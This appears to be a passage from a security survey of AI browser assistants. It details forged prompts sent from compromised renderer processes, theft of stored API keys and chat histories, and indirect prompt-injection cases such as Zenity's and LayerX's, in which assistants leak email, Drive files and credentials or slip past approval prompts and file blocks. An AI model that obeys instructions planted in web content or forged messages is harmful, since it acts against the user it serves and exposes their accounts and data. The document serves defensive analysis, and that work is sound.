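Browsers used to place pages from different websites in the same renderer process, as Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov of Google explained in *Site Isolation* (2019). An attacker who took over the process could read the data of every site in it. Chrome adopted site isolation in 2018, giving each site its own process. According to Lee and colleagues, this neutralised 94 reported bugs of a kind that lets one site run code in another, and increased memory use by 9 to 13 percent.

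An attacker who controls a renderer process can still forge messages from an extension's content script. But according to Chromium's documentation, a compromised renderer should not be able to read another site's cookies or saved passwords, or turn on the microphone without the user's consent. For many such requests, the browser process checks its own record of which site the renderer belongs to, so the attacker gains nothing by lying about its site.

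Site isolation has gaps. On Android, Chrome gives a separate process only to some sites, mainly those where the user has entered a password. Even on desktop computers, subdomains of one site can share a process, and Kilger, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *State of Browser Process-Isolation* that only 6 percent of the popular domains they studied had enabled any relevant protection. The attack described by Lee and colleagues does not depend on these gaps, because the attacker stays inside one site's process and has the assistant visit the other sites.

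### How the team chose the products

In October 2025, the team searched the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent". From the first 40 results, they took the extensions that accept instructions and use a language model to carry them out on web pages. They added extensions with more than 4,000 stars on GitHub, which brought the total to seven. They also included BrowserOS and Vibe, the only open-source agentic browsers under active development that they could find.

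Some of the products, such as Nanobrowser and BrowserOS, can carry out general tasks on websites, while others mainly summarize open tabs or fill in text. All nine ran the program that communicates with the model in a separate process from web pages. Vibe divided the work somewhat differently from the extensions, running the assistant panel in its own renderer process, but it kept the same separation. The developers had therefore considered hostile pages, but they mishandled messages from the processes that display those pages.

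### How demanding the assumption is

The attack requires an exploitable flaw in the renderer. Lee and colleagues report at least one such flaw every two months, or at least 18 from 2023 to 2025. They count 295 catalogued Chrome flaws of all kinds in those three years, including about six memory errors a month. In older versions, Chrome 69 to 73, Google counted between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs per release, according to Computerworld.

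These figures show that such flaws keep turning up, but an attacker may not have one when they need it. Google has usually released a fix by the time a flaw appears in the catalogue, so the attacker must either find a flaw before Google does or catch a user whose browser is out of date. The conference committee that accepted the paper raised this as a concern. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers get Chromium's security fixes late, which makes catching an out-of-date browser fairly realistic.

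The team tested the products on Chromium 130, an outdated version, and exploited two known flaws, one of which bypassed an internal barrier in the browser's JavaScript engine. Taking over a renderer can therefore require more than one flaw. The test confirms what an attacker can do after taking over a renderer, but provides little evidence of how easily they could do so in an up-to-date browser.

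An attacker who forges a prompt does not need a further flaw to escape from the renderer. Escape flaws are much rarer than flaws that compromise the renderer itself. In *Extending a Hand to Attackers*, Kim and Lee (2023) counted 196 Chrome bugs in 2022 that might have let an attacker read and write a renderer's memory, but only five that would have then let the attacker escape the process.

For some goals, the attacker may not need a memory error either. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) considers an attacker who knows nothing about an assistant's internals and plants instructions in a web page to make the assistant carry data there from another site. Lee and colleagues also tried hidden instructions, which got BrowserOS to open an address chosen by the attacker in 89 percent of attempts and Nanobrowser in 52 percent. An attacker who only wanted that would have little reason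 to use a valuable browser flaw. A forged prompt is more useful for a longer task, or against an assistant that ignores instructions in pages.

### A forged message that becomes the user's prompt

The browser gives content scripts functions for sending messages to the background script, but hides these functions from the website's own scripts in the same process. This restriction applies only to JavaScript, so an attacker who can run native code in the process can bypass it and use the browser's message system directly.

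In the first attack, which the team calls malicious prompt injection, the compromised renderer sends a message in the format the panel uses for a new task. The browser process checks whether that renderer hosts the assistant's content script. The check passes because the assistant is active on the attacker's page, so the browser delivers the message, and the background script forwards the text to the model as the user's request.

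The attacker doesn't have to compromise the panel or the background script, and can ask for anything the product normally does.

### Requests for stored conversations and keys

The second attack reads the assistant's stored data without involving the model. Assistants keep data between sessions, including past conversations and API keys (secret codes that let a program use a paid AI service on the user's account). Most of the nine products kept this data in extension storage, which Chrome makes available to content scripts by default. The compromised renderer forges a content-script request for a stored entry, and the browser process returns the entry.

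HARPA AI used a safer kind of storage that only pages with the extension's own origin can open. A content script has the origin of the website it runs in, so it could not read the data directly. But HARPA AI also let content scripts request entries by message, and the attacker could get the data that way.

The table shows what the team obtained from each product. The user numbers come from the Chrome Web Store.

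| Product | Popularity | What a forged prompt could have the assistant do | What the storage attack obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserOS | 7,400 stars | Read pages, click, type, open addresses, use chat history | API key |
| Vibe | 82 stars | Read pages, use chat history | API key |
| Nanobrowser | 50,000 users | Read pages, click, type, open addresses, use chat history | API key, chat history |
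| Eko | 4,700 stars | Read pages, click, type, open addresses | API key, chat history |
| Magical | 300,000 users | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
| Bardeen | 200,000 users | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
| HARPA AI | 400,000 users | Read pages, use chat history | API key, chat history |
| Sider | 6 million users | Read pages | API key, email address, chat history |
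| WebPilot | 40,000 users | Nothing | API key, chat history |

The first attack failed against WebPilot because it only summarizes certain pages and cannot control a website. Only BrowserOS, Nanobrowser and Eko gave the attacker the full set of actions needed to operate other sites. Sider accounts for about six million of the seven million extension users in the sample, but a forged prompt could only make it read pages. For most of those users, the theft of chat histories and keys was probably the greater danger.

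### A stolen paper and a phishing email

The team combined these actions in two demonstrations. In the first, the victim used BrowserOS and was logged in to HotCRP, a website where researchers submit papers to conferences. When BrowserOS loaded the attacker's page, the forged prompt made the assistant go to HotCRP, download the victim's paper, summarize the abstract and open the attacker's website with the summary in the URL. The attacker could read the summary in the website's server logs. The team used a test copy of HotCRP, so no real submission was at risk.

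The second demonstration used both attacks against Nanobrowser. The attacker first took the victim's conversation history from storage. The history showed that the victim had opened a job advertisement and asked Nanobrowser to look for suitable candidates. The attacker then used a forged prompt to make the assistant write a recruitment email containing a malicious link and send it from the victim's Gmail account to a person the attacker had chosen. The recipient would have seen a genuine sender and a plausible subject.

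Lee and colleagues argue that hidden text in a web page is unlikely to accomplish such tasks, because their own attempts failed whenever the task needed several actions. They tested only two products and one way of writing the hidden text, which is too little to support such a general conclusion. Zenity's calendar invitation got Comet to leak local files, which also took several steps. A forged prompt does remove one source of failure, because the assistant has no conflicting user request to follow.

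### The two missing checks

Both attacks succeeded because developers assumed that only trusted parts of their product would send prompts or ask for stored data. The background script did not check where a prompt came from, and the storage gave a content script running beside a hostile page the same access as the panel.

Neither precaution was new. Chromium's engineers had long distrusted messages from renderer processes. Lukasz Anforowicz, writing for Chrome's Site Isolation team, had asked extension developers to restrict what messages from content scripts can trigger and to treat flaws of this kind as high-severity.

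In its general advice for extensions, Google also tells developers to check that a message has not come from a compromised content script, but the accompanying sample code only checks whether the message requests an allowed action. An extension that used this code would still have accepted the forged prompts, because starting a task is an allowed action.

Kim and Lee had already found 59 flaws in 40 ordinary extensions, and for most of them they also assumed a compromised renderer. They blamed an architecture that relies on extension developers to get these checks right, even though many of them know little about browser internals. Their alternative, FistBump, moves content scripts out of the web page's process and increases running times by up to 13 percent. It would presumably stop both attacks on assistants too, because a compromised page could no longer impersonate a content script.

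The newer study shares an author with this earlier work, and the conference committee questioned how much it added. Lee and colleagues reply that they imitate the panel, a part of the product that assistants trust completely. The technique is very similar, but the result can be much worse because a forged message to a password manager can use only the functions its developers wrote, whereas an assistant's "new task" function accepts any request in ordinary language.

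### Checking who sent a prompt

The team's first guideline is that the background script should accept prompts only from the panel. The script can check this by comparing the sender's origin and page address with the panel's. A forged message carries the address of the attacker's website, so it fails the check. Chrome's browser process supplies the origin and address, so the attacker can't change them. Chromium treats any way for a compromised renderer to falsify them as a security bug.

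A content script has the same extension ID as the panel, so a developer who checks only that part of the label would let the forged prompt through.

This fix takes only a few lines of code and no extra model call. Lee and colleagues provide a sample but no measurements of it, so the argument for the check depends on how Chrome labels messages. That seems sufficient against the attacker they describe. They explicitly exclude an attacker who has taken over the panel or the background script.

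### Restricting and reducing stored data

The second guideline is to close storage to content scripts. In Chrome, a developer can do this with a single setting for extension storage. A content script then has to request entries from the background script, which returns only those on a short list of harmless ones, such as the user's colour theme. The panel can still read the storage directly, so developers only have to rewrite the content script. Vibe would need more work because it has no such setting, so its browser process would have to enforce the rule itself.

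The third guideline is to keep that list as short as possible and handle private data in the background script. Sider, for example, gave content scripts the user's API key so they could test whether a model was available. The background script could have run the test and reported only the result. HARPA AI shows why developers need this guideline as well as the second, since protecting storage does little good if the background script sends out the stored data on request.

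Lee and colleagues do not measure the drawbacks of either change. These are probably small, because the browser already has the necessary functions and most of the data never needed to reach a web page.

### The guardrail and its limits

The fourth guideline is to preserve the user's intention after the prompt has reached the assistant. It mainly addresses indirect prompt injection, which can mislead the assistant even when the prompt comes from the real panel.

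BrowserOS and Nanobrowser both use a planner, which decides the next steps, and a navigator, which chooses each click or address. The team's guardrail keeps web page content away from the planner. Before the navigator acts, a second language model compares the proposed action with the user's prompt, the plan and the earlier actions, and blocks the action if it is inconsistent with them.

To measure the effect on normal work, the team used 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of tests on working copies of websites. For each task, they also planted an instruction telling the assistant to open an unrelated address. For BrowserOS, which puts markers around page text to show that it is untrusted, they designed the instructions to break out of those markers.

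| Result | BrowserOS | Nanobrowser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without the guardrail | 20% | 27% |
| Tasks completed with it | 14% | 29% |
| Attacks that succeeded without it | 89% | 52% |
| Attacks that succeeded with it | 0% | 0% |

In BrowserOS, most of the protection came from the change to the planner. With that change, the navigator still tried to follow the hidden instruction in 15 of the 100 attempts, and the second model blocked all 15. Nanobrowser already kept page content from its planner, so all of its improvement came from the second model.

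With the guardrail, BrowserOS went from 20 completed tasks to 14, losing almost a third of its successes. Lee and colleagues call the loss modest, at 6 percent, but that figure is in percentage points. With only 100 tasks, some of the difference could be chance, as could Nanobrowser's small gain. One failure shows how the guardrail can interfere with a task. The user asked for a trending post on a forum, but the planner could not see how the page was sorted and chose the first post.

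The team also concludes from Nanobrowser's results that the second model never blocked a legitimate action. The completion rate can't establish this, because Nanobrowser failed about seven in ten tasks and wrongly blocked actions could have caused some of those failures. The team also doesn't report how much time or money the extra model call adds to each action.

The perfect score against attacks came from a rather easy test. Each hidden instruction was to take one action, visiting a website unrelated to the user's task. If the user had asked the assistant to send an email and an attacker changed only the recipient, the second model would have much less to detect. The attacks also targeted BrowserOS's markers, not the guardrail. The second model reads the navigator's explanation for each action, and text in a web page can influence that explanation, so an attacker might be able to supply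 a convincing excuse.

The guardrail also can't stop a forged prompt. It compares each action with the user's request, so if the attacker wrote that request, the attacker's actions will match it. A product would therefore need to check the sender first.

### What the sample can't show about closed products

The team chose open-source browsers because their code is much easier to examine closely than a closed browser's. They did not test Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge or Claude in Chrome. All nine products tested were vulnerable, which suggests a common mistake, but the team found them through one search phrase and a list of popular projects, so we can't tell from this sample how common the mistake is among the largest vendors.

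Like BrowserOS, Comet runs its agent as a built-in extension, but Comet accepted commands from Perplexity's web pages. A compromised renderer showing the attacker's site could not impersonate one of those pages. If Comet checks every message that carries a prompt against its list of trusted domains, the list should stop the attacker in this study, though it did not stop Weizman's extension.

In describing the security of Gemini in Chrome, Google acknowledges that a compromised agent with no restrictions could endanger other websites by becoming "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Google restricts the agent with what it calls origin sets and has another model, the critic, review the agent's actions. Only a test or a review of the code could establish whether Chrome also checks the source of each prompt inside the browser.

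### The vendors' responses

Lee and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors of all nine products and shared their guidelines. When the paper was finished, BrowserOS had addressed the problems, and the researchers were still waiting to hear from the other vendors.

BrowserOS then changed its design, and the new version had a worse form of the same flaw. The panel now sent prompts as web requests to an MCP server on the user's computer, instead of sending them to a background script. The team found that an attacker-controlled page could send a forged request to that server. This required no memory error, so the attacker only needed the user or the assistant to open the page.

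A website can reach a server that listens only to its own computer, because the browser runs on that computer and sends requests on behalf of the websites it displays. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, had a similar flaw. According to Rapid7 (2026), a malicious website could open tabs or change cookies through OpenClaw's local browser controls. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this by rejecting such requests when they come from another website.

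The table's results for BrowserOS may not apply to the current product. They come from version 0.28.1, long before BrowserOS released a completely rewritten agent and a major update to its MCP server on March 4, 2026.

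## What the cases share, and how they differ from instructions hidden in pages

In most of the attacks on internal instruction channels, the receiving program ran a check that gave a correct result. ShadowPrompt's onboarding message did come from an address under claude.ai, and the page in Chrome's Gemini panel did have Gemini's address. The programs wrongly took these addresses as proof of who had written the message or page.

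The table compares all the cases except HashJack, whose text reached the model as background about a page, and SquareX's false panels, which deceived the user instead of the assistant.

| Case | Attacker's starting point | Channel written to | What the receiver checked | What it should have known | Power gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man in the Prompt | Extension with access to the chat page | Prompt box | That the user was logged in | Whether the user had entered the text | Answers drawn from the user's account |
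| CometJacking | Link or redirect | Prompt carried in the link | Nothing about the sender | Whether the user wanted the task | Email and calendar data |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | Extension | Gemini's page inside the panel | The page's address | Whether an extension had altered the page | Files, screenshots, camera, microphone |
| SquareX's attack on Comet | Extension loaded in developer mode | Perplexity page that could start local programs | Probably the page's address | Which code in the page made the request | Programs on the computer |
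| ShadowPrompt | Any website | Onboarding message | That the sender was under claude.ai | Whether Anthropic's own code had sent it | Any prompt |
| ClaudeBleed | Extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | Onboarding message, approvals, approval mode | That the sender was claude.ai | Which code had sent it, and what the user had approved | Any prompt, and some approvals |
| Forged click in Claude in Chrome | Extension with access to claude.ai | Onboarding button | That the task was on the list | Whether the click was a trusted event | Nine preset tasks |
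| Permission setting in Claude's panel | No outside route known | The panel's address | That the setting was present | Whether the user had agreed to an unattended task | A session without approvals |
| BragJack on Comet | Extension | Page at a Perplexity test address | That the address was on the list | Whether an extension had altered the page | Agent, files, history, screenshots |
| BragJack on Edge | Extension | Trusted Microsoft page | Prompt and mode, apparently separately | Whether the prompt belonged to that mode | Agent |
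| BragJack on Opera Neon and Claude | Extension | A page the assistant trusted | Probably the page's address | Whether an extension had altered the page | Agent |
| Forged prompts in eight products | Website plus a memory error | Message that starts a task | That the assistant was active on the page | Whether the panel had sent it | From reading pages to operating other sites |
| Forged data requests in nine products | Website plus a memory error | Request for stored data | That the assistant was active on the page | Whether the attacker's page had made the request | API keys, chat histories, personal details |
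| BrowserOS after its redesign | Any website | Local server that accepts prompts | Apparently nothing about the sender | Which website had sent the request | Any prompt |

### Five classes of attack

The cases fall into five classes. Some cases belong to two, usually because the attacker had to get past two checks.

**Altering the trusted page.** The assistant takes commands from a web page that the browser lets an extension change. The Gemini panel and BragJack attacks work this way, as does SquareX's attack on Comet. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm's security bulletin, says Weizman reached Claude in Chrome through a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel.

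In some cases, the attacker runs code at an address on the assistant's list of trusted origins and sends a message from there. ShadowPrompt is the clearest example, because the outdated CAPTCHA reached the browser unaltered. ClaudeBleed also used a trusted origin, but its script ran inside a claude.ai page and so changed a trusted page too. BragJack's attack on Comet needed both a page that could be altered and a list that included a test address.

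Man in the Prompt used a script to fill in the prompt, and CometJacking used a link. In both, the attacker's text went where the user's own text would normally go, and the service submitted it without confirming that the user wanted to send it.

**Forging an approval or a setting.** The attacker fakes a decision that belongs to the user. In ClaudeBleed, an extension supplied approvals and later opened a panel that skipped them. The permission setting in Claude's panel address would have had the same effect. CometJacking falls partly into this class because its link also changed where Comet searched. The attack on Edge does too, because it restored the agent's ability to act. The forged click belongs both here and with the filled-in prompts because it imitated a user action that also selected a prompt.

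In some cases, the attacker forges an internal message by imitating another part of the product. The compromised renderers did this by sending messages in the panel's format, and the web page did it by sending prompts to BrowserOS's local server. A forged request for stored data exploits the same weakness but contains no prompt.

Trail of Bits sorts attacks on agentic browsers by four trust zones and four classes of violation. Sorting them by the missing check is more useful for repairs, because protecting a vendor's page from extensions does not stop attacks through prefilled links.

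An attacker can also write to something the assistant will consult later. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, a review of 2025, describes a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas called Tainted Memories. Attackers could exploit it through cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send another site a request that carries the user's login. The request added instructions to the assistant's long-term memory, where they persisted across sessions. These instructions resemble a forged internal message, except that the assistant might not act on them until days later.

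### What Zenity did without an internal channel

Indirect prompt injection, the more familiar route, doesn't require access to any of these channels. At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated how much an attacker can do with only text hidden in ordinary content. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* names the attacks after ClickFix, a trick that uses a false error message to get a person to run a harmful command. In the attack on Claude, the victim received a malicious email and asked Claude to summarize the inbox. Claude leaked the victim's Gmail and shared their entire Google Drive. The attacker also took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts, using a second copy of Claude to reset the passwords. The attack relied on a tool that lets Claude run code in any open page, which gave the attacker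 much the same power as an XSS flaw on every site Claude visited.

In Comet, the user asked the assistant to accept a calendar invitation. Instructions in the invitation sent it to the attacker's website, where it found further instructions. Following these, it could read local files or, if the user's 1Password extension was unlocked, take over the password vault. After Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files, Zenity got around the block twice by writing the file addresses in forms the block didn't recognise. Zenity's summary doesn't date these bypasses, so at least one may have come before February 2026, when Zenity confirmed that the block worked.

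Zenity calls these "0-click" attacks because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The user still has to give the assistant a task that leads it to the hidden text. In Zenity's earlier work on Comet, that task was a routine request to accept an invitation, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). Zenity uses the term "Intent Collision" for this technique, in which instructions buried in ordinary content redirect the agent to act for the attacker. A forged prompt need not involve a collision, because the attacker can start a task when the user has asked for nothing.

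SC Media's and Zenity's accounts of how well Gemini did are hard to reconcile. According to SC Media, Gemini was the only assistant that did well, since Zenity couldn't get it to interfere with local files and got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces. But Zenity reports in its own summary that Gemini used a Jupyter notebook, a programming tool on the victim's machine, to open a shell, which runs commands on the computer and can normally read and change files. SC Media's statement about local files may therefore apply only to files that Gemini opens directly.

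Most of the details come from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, but the vendors' responses support at least some of them. SC Media reports that Google patched every flaw Zenity had submitted and paid $1,000, while the other four vendors said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or didn't consider them worth fixing. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some vendors argued the behaviour was intended.

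LayerX found a similar weakness in another set of products. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that LayerX's BioShocking attack gave six agentic browsers and extensions a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, and all six then copied login credentials for the attacker.

One of Zenity's demonstrations combined the two kinds of attack. Instructions hidden in a web page led Atlas to fill the victim's Amazon cart and enter the attacker's delivery address. Atlas couldn't check out, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. The request was in effect a forged prompt, because Rufus received it from the customer's own account, in the place where customers write. An agent that can type into other assistants can therefore turn an indirect prompt injection into a forged prompt.

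### The same action requested by the user and by a page

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, comes close to a direct comparison of the two routes. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Firefox AI Mode and Comet to find out whether an assistant compromised by prompt injection could carry data between origins that the browser normally keeps apart.

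The researchers built test websites on two domains and questioned each assistant by hand. Some tests checked which frames, tabs and form fields the assistant read. Others checked whether it would act on a page or reuse information from earlier chats. Because the method records only what an assistant did, it can't always show whether an assistant that did nothing was unable to act or had refused.

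When the user asked about a page, four of the seven products (Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet) also read frames inside it from other origins. A hostile advertisement in a page could therefore try to make the assistant copy the page's contents into a form the advertiser controlled. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft in Atlas, both from an inner frame to the outer page and in the opposite direction. For the other three products, they found the necessary conditions but no working injection. Those three are "affected" only in the sense that their protection depends on the model ignoring the attacker's text.

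Firefox took the most cautious approach. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, it gave its assistant only the text of the outer page and showed the user the resulting prompt. Copilot ignored frames but freely read several tabs at once. It also said it couldn't operate websites, but the version that Forever Security and Zenity attacked later in the year could.

The study's tests of typing into a web page are the most relevant to forged prompts. When the user asked the assistant to enter text, Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet all did so, although Comet would not fill in passwords. Roesner and Kohlbrenner then put the instruction on the page and told the assistant to do what the page said. Atlas complied, but the other three declined, and one of them replied, "I cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content".

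Three of the four assistants accepted a harmless request from the user but rejected the same request from a page, even though the user had told them to follow the page's instructions. So they judged the request largely by its source. If an attacker can write to the panel's channel, these assistants would treat the attacker's instructions as the user's.

The injection was deliberately simple, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated one might succeed. Six months later, Zenity demonstrated injections that did succeed against all three assistants that had declined the simple one. Refusing an instruction because of its source still gives some protection against hidden text, but none against a forged prompt.

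Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found a way to mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed the animals that a fictional Alice had mentioned liking on several websites. If one of those sites had maliciously added a false animal, Comet might have included it. They suggest that a fake bank page could plant a false telephone number in the same way, and that the assistant might repeat it long after the user had left the page. A system that looks only for commands would not catch the false number.

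### What training and filters look for

To defend against indirect prompt injection, developers train a model to treat text from web pages and emails as material to work on, and to follow instructions only from the user and the vendor. A filter applies the same principle by scanning a page for sentences addressed to the assistant, which an ordinary news article is unlikely to contain.

Neither can work the same way on the assistant panel, where almost every message is an instruction. A filter that blocked commands there would also block the user's own. Ankura similarly says that with BragJack, the model's safeguards never treat a forced prompt as untrusted content. Training a model to follow the user's instructions more reliably can even help the attacker, because the model will also follow forged ones more reliably.

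Protection against hidden text also depends on the product identifying for the model which text came from a page. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes Comet picking up hidden instructions from a screenshot. Brave blamed the failure of products to keep the user's words separate from web content when they assemble the prompt. In such a product, page text can gain some of the authority of a user's request without the attacker using an internal channel.

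The usual distinction between direct and indirect injection doesn't fit forged prompts very well. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, defines direct injection as someone typing a malicious instruction into the chat box. Developers normally worry about this because the user might be trying to misuse the assistant. A forged prompt also arrives in the chat box or its equivalent, but the user is the victim. A defence designed to catch malicious users won't help much if the forged request is one an honest user might make.

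Attackers will probably continue to prefer indirect injection when it works, because sending an email is easier than getting someone to install an extension. Indirect injection is also harder for vendors to eliminate. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away". Forged prompts usually depend on a particular missing check, which a vendor can add. Until the vendor adds it, forged prompts are likely to be more reliable than indirect injection, since the attacker doesn't have to get the model to abandon the user's task.

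### What the resistance figures measure

Developers' figures on prompt injection measure attacks that arrive through content the model reads. Anthropic's result for Cowork, for example, covers hostile instructions that the model encounters while working. Every attack in the original set of tests failed against three Claude models. Even a perfect score on such tests would not rule out ClaudeBleed.

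Even for hidden text, zero successes in an original set of attacks is weaker evidence than zero successes by people who are free to invent new attacks. Zenity's attack on Claude doesn't necessarily contradict the result, because Zenity may have used an older model or an older version of the extension. The guardrail's perfect score for BrowserOS and Nanobrowser should be read with the same caution.

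There may be no comparable figure for Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, found no safety evaluations specific to Comet, no outside testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection but had not documented how it tested Comet or what it found. In the conference talk *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) says vendors rely mainly on the model's safety training for protection. If he is right, the missing figures would measure the most important defence against hidden text.

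The same kind of test would measure something different if it were run on forged prompts. If a tester sent the panel 100 requests to summarize the latest emails and forward the summary to a named address, a high success rate would show that the assistant does its job, and a low one would make the product worse for its users. The useful measurement is how many of those requests an outsider can deliver, which depends on the software around the model.

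### When the model refuses or asks

The model can still judge a request by its content. Claude refused some of the requests LayerX sent through the trusted channel and asked for confirmation before carrying out others. This protection was unreliable, since LayerX also got Claude to share a Drive file with an outsider. A forged prompt therefore makes the model treat the attacker's request as the user's, but doesn't automatically remove limits that also apply to the user.

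These limits stop only a small part of what an attacker might want. Weizman asked Comet only for an emailed summary of recent messages, which an employee might also request before a meeting. The model can't tell from the wording of such a request whether the recipient is a colleague or a thief, and if it refused them all, it would lose one of its main uses.

Asking the user for confirmation can help even when the task looks ordinary, because the user knows whether they requested it. Confirmation may work better against forged prompts than against hidden text. If an approval request appears while the user is reading the news and has given the assistant no task, the user can tell that something is wrong. In Zenity's attacks, the user had just started a task, so a request to open a page or run a step might have looked like part of it.

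But asking for approval protects the user only if the attacker can't answer the request or prevent it from appearing. In ClaudeBleed, the attacker's extension could at first answer Claude's question itself, and after Anthropic's patch it could open a panel that skipped approvals. AI Central reports that LayerX got past the patch within three hours.

Really asking the user for approval is not always enough either. Zenity says its attack on Claude worked in "ask before acting" mode, but doesn't explain whether the victim approved the harmful steps or was never asked. Confirmation requests stopped many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injections, but the two researchers cite earlier work showing that people don't reliably notice warnings and that frequent requests make them less careful.

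Some attacks, such as starting the camera from Chrome's Gemini panel or requesting stored API keys from a compromised renderer, send the model no prompt, so it cannot refuse them.

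## The objection that a malicious extension already controls the browser

More than half of the cases compared above begin with a malicious extension in the victim's browser, so a sceptic can fairly ask why the attacker needs the assistant. An extension with access to every website can read the user's email, record passwords as the user types them, and fill in forms and click buttons in the user's name. A user who has installed one has already lost most of what a hijacked assistant could leak, so on this view the assistant's flaws add little risk.

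LayerX, which has spent two years demonstrating attacks on assistants, has also published some of the best evidence for the objection. Its *Invisible Threats Can Easily Turn a Chrome Extension into a Host-Level RCE* describes an extension that added its own code to programs the user downloaded from legitimate websites. When the user opened one of these programs, it still worked, but the added code ran too, so the extension could reach the whole computer without any AI. LayerX concludes that "installing an untrusted extension is functionally equivalent to installing malware".

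Google replied to LayerX that social engineering is outside Chrome's threat model. Mozilla pointed out that an extension with access to all websites can change them, including where their links lead. LayerX accepts both replies as technically accurate.

### Where Chromium draws the line

Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* supports much of the objection. Chromium considers it "working as intended" that an extension can read passwords or email on a site the user has let it access, since password managers need the same access. The extension can also run scripts in the page's main world, as LayerX's did on claude.ai, and remove the security rules a website sends with its pages. Chromium regards neither as a bug, because an extension with access to the site can already read and change everything there.

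Chromium also excludes most attacks that rely on persuading the user to turn on developer mode and load an extension by hand. Such an extension can copy the ID of a genuine one, and by default it can read every file on the disk. This supports Perplexity's complaint about SquareX's attack on Comet, which used an imitation extension.

But the FAQ considers it a security bug if an extension can read a site's data without permission for that site, and generally also if it can read local files the user hasn't shared with it. Extensions may not read or change the browser's own pages, such as the settings page. Even the debugger permission, which lets an extension operate any website and carries a broad warning, should not let it change the browser's settings or run its own programs on the computer.

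In Chromium, the user grants an extension access to particular sites and functions, and an extension that gets more access than that has broken a rule, whatever its maker intended. An extension can therefore have partial control of the browser, a possibility the objection leaves out.

Google has fixed breaches of these limits and paid rewards for reports of them. SecurityWeek reported that a 2020 update to Chrome 85 fixed a flaw that let a malicious extension read local files. It also reported that Google paid $10,000 in 2021 for a memory error that attackers could exploit only with a malicious extension. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allow rewards for clever flaws "at any severity".

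Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a separate programme for extensions that Google makes itself. Design mistakes are likely to qualify if they substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. ClaudeBleed would presumably have met that test if Claude in Chrome had been Google's product.

Chrome's developers had two main concerns about extensions from the start, malicious ones and "benign-but-buggy" ones (Chromium Blog, *Security in Depth*, 2009). The objection covers only the first kind, but Claude in Chrome fits the second. In ClaudeBleed, the missing check was in Anthropic's own extension, and Anthropic could have added it no matter what else the user had installed.

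### What an extension gains through the assistant

The table compares what an extension normally needs for each power with what it needed when it went through an assistant.

| Power | By itself | Through an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading Gmail, Drive and GitHub | Access to each site, with a warning to the user | Access to claude.ai (ClaudeBleed) |
| Acting on many other sites | Access to each site, or the debugger permission | Control of one page that commands the agent |
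| Reading local files | A setting the user has to turn on, or files the user shares | Control of the trusted page in Chrome or Comet |
| Using the camera and microphone | The user's consent | Control of the panel's page in Chrome |
| Listing the browsing history | The history permission, which has its own warning | Control of a trusted page in Comet |

The clearest gains for a malicious extension are access to local files and the camera. An extension might be able to use the camera through a video-call site that already had the user's consent, but it needed no such site when it used the Gemini panel.

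In ClaudeBleed, LayerX's extension declared no permissions and needed only to run a script on claude.ai, yet it reached Gmail, Drive and GitHub. The user had agreed to let it change claude.ai, but not to let it read email.

A malicious extension gains less from prompt injection the more access it already has. Unit 42 describes an extension called "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control", which had access to all websites and the debugger permission. It accepted more than 30 kinds of command from a remote server, which let its operator fill in forms, take screenshots, read the browsing history and run code in the active tab. If the user was logged in to their bank in that tab, the code ran with that login.

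Fixing Copilot in Edge would do very little to stop an attacker who owns such an extension. Weizman gained only control of the agent there, and this extension could already do much of what the agent could, so the agent would mainly have saved the attacker some programming. The same is true of Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome if the attacker already has access to every site.

Unit 42's other examples include Supersonic AI, an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook. It needed to read messages to summarize them and draft replies, but it also sent their full contents to an outside server. In Unit 42's test, the contents it sent included a one-time login code. An attacker who wants only the text of someone's email can therefore get it this way, without forging a prompt.

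The objection is strongest when the extension has broad access and the assistant has no special access to the computer. It is weakest for an extension that can change only one chat website, such as a tool that stores prompts for Claude. Neither the user nor a reviewer would expect that tool to send email.

Some attacks required no malicious extension. In Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, the user only had to visit a website, and CometJacking needed only a link. Attackers could also exploit a flaw in a legitimate extension. For example, a website that could make a prompt manager extension run a script on claude.ai could have used that script for ClaudeBleed. No researcher has reported doing this, but Kim and Lee found dozens of flaws in ordinary extensions.

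### How often people install hostile extensions

Weizman's attack matters in practice because malicious extensions often reach many people. In a case made public in January 2026, OX Security found two Chrome extensions, with more than 900,000 users between them, that copied conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. According to TechRadar's *This new malware campaign is stealing chat logs via Chrome extensions*, both imitated a genuine AI sidebar with about a million users. The extensions asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", then sent complete conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to a remote server every 30 minutes.

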